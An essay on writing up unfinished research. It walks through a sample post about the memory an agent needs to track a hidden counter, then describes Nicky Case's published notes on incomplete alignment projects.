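A useful write-up of unfinished work covers the original question, what the author established and how confident they are in it, what failed, what a successor should try, and how long the work took. The results and the author's confidence in them need the most care. Readers should be able to tell whether a statement has been checked in Lean, held in every case the author tried, or is a hunch. The author should also separate confidence that a result is true from confidence that it is new.

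By the end of week 13, Ruth has proved her lemma for one simple family of environments and knows why the proof doesn't extend to others. One of her correspondents cares about the simple family, so she will continue, but first she publishes this post:

> **How much memory does an agent need to keep count?**
>
> **Example.** Every second, a bell rings with probability one half. At each ring a hidden counter moves from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or from 2 back to 0. At the end of a long test, a lamp lights if the counter is at 0. An agent hears the bell and has to give the probability that the lamp will light. With three memory states, it can keep count and always be right. With two, it can do essentially no better than always answering 1/3, which gives an average squared error of 2/9. An agent with one state can do that too.
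>
> **Original question.** If an agent has K memory states and sees only part of its environment, how far from the truth must its predictions be? I know some automata theory and was looking for a question where it would help.
>
> **What I established.** Suppose the counter has N positions and N is prime. An agent with N memory states can predict the lamp perfectly. With fewer than N, its advantage over an agent with one state approaches zero as the test gets longer. If the bell keeps ringing, an agent with fewer than N states must return to an earlier state after fewer than N rings. Because N is prime, repeating that loop takes the counter through every position. The agent's memory state is therefore compatible with all N positions, and in a long test they become equally likely.
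>
> An agent that could look back over the whole history would only have to sort histories into two groups, "lamp" and "no lamp". The extra memory is needed because the agent has to update at every ring.
>
> **How sure I am.** Lean has checked the proof for agents that update their memory by fixed rules. I think it also works for agents that update at random, but I haven't written that out. The claim is false if N isn't prime. With six positions, for example, two memory states are enough to tell odd from even, and the lamp never lights on an odd number. I found no earlier version in two weeks of searching, but an automata theorist may know one.
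>
> **What failed.** I tried to extend the result to an agent that sees the lamp after every ring and predicts whether it will be lit after the next one. The extension is false even with three positions. An agent with two memory states can remember whether the lamp is lit now. A lit lamp will be off after the next ring, and an unlit one will be lit with probability one half, so the average error falls from 2/9 to 1/6. My proof needs every position to remain equally likely, and each look at the lamp rules some of them out. Two attempts to repair the proof failed for this reason.
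>
> **What I would try next.** I would make the lamp unreliable, so that each look reveals only a little, and find out how the error depends on its reliability. There are known limits on how well a machine with K memory states can tell two biased coins apart, and they may help. I wouldn't try to repair the counting argument again.
>
> **Time and tools.** The project took thirteen weeks: one on small cases, two on the literature, two on definitions, three on the proof and five on the extension that failed. An AI system suggested trying prime numbers and wrote the Lean proof. I wrote this post.

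A reader can check the example and the counterexample by hand in a few minutes, without trusting Ruth or Lean. Someone who works on agents that see the lamp can skip to the obstacle. The post also follows LessWrong's rule for new writers, since the Lean proof counts as code and Ruth wrote the English herself. The post would look neater without the failed extension, but then the next person might also spend five weeks trying it.

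An account of how long the work took is useful, though easy to leave out. Funders can use it to judge whether the schedule for the project's next stage is realistic, and other theorists, who mostly see finished papers, can compare it with their own slow progress.

People can publish much rougher work than this. Nicky Case (2024), who usually writes for a general audience, posted notes on six unfinished alignment projects. One was an idea about the game theory of agents that modify themselves, though the most developed were software prototypes. Case sorted the projects by how far along they were, listed open challenges under the more developed ones, and invited readers to build on the work and cite the post.

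One project was a way for an AI system to learn a person's values by asking questions and updating probabilities. Case spent more than a week on a prototype and an outline, then discovered that another group had posted nearly the same idea less than two months earlier. Case left the project in the notes, linked to the other group's paper, and listed the differences that might still be useful.

Another project tried to replicate a finding that a language model could guess a writer's gender from their prose with about 80% accuracy. Case got only about 64% and explained that the original study had used a version of the model that was no longer available. Rewriting the essays in various ways changed the guesses in a pattern that Case couldn't explain, and the notes list it as a mystery for someone to solve.
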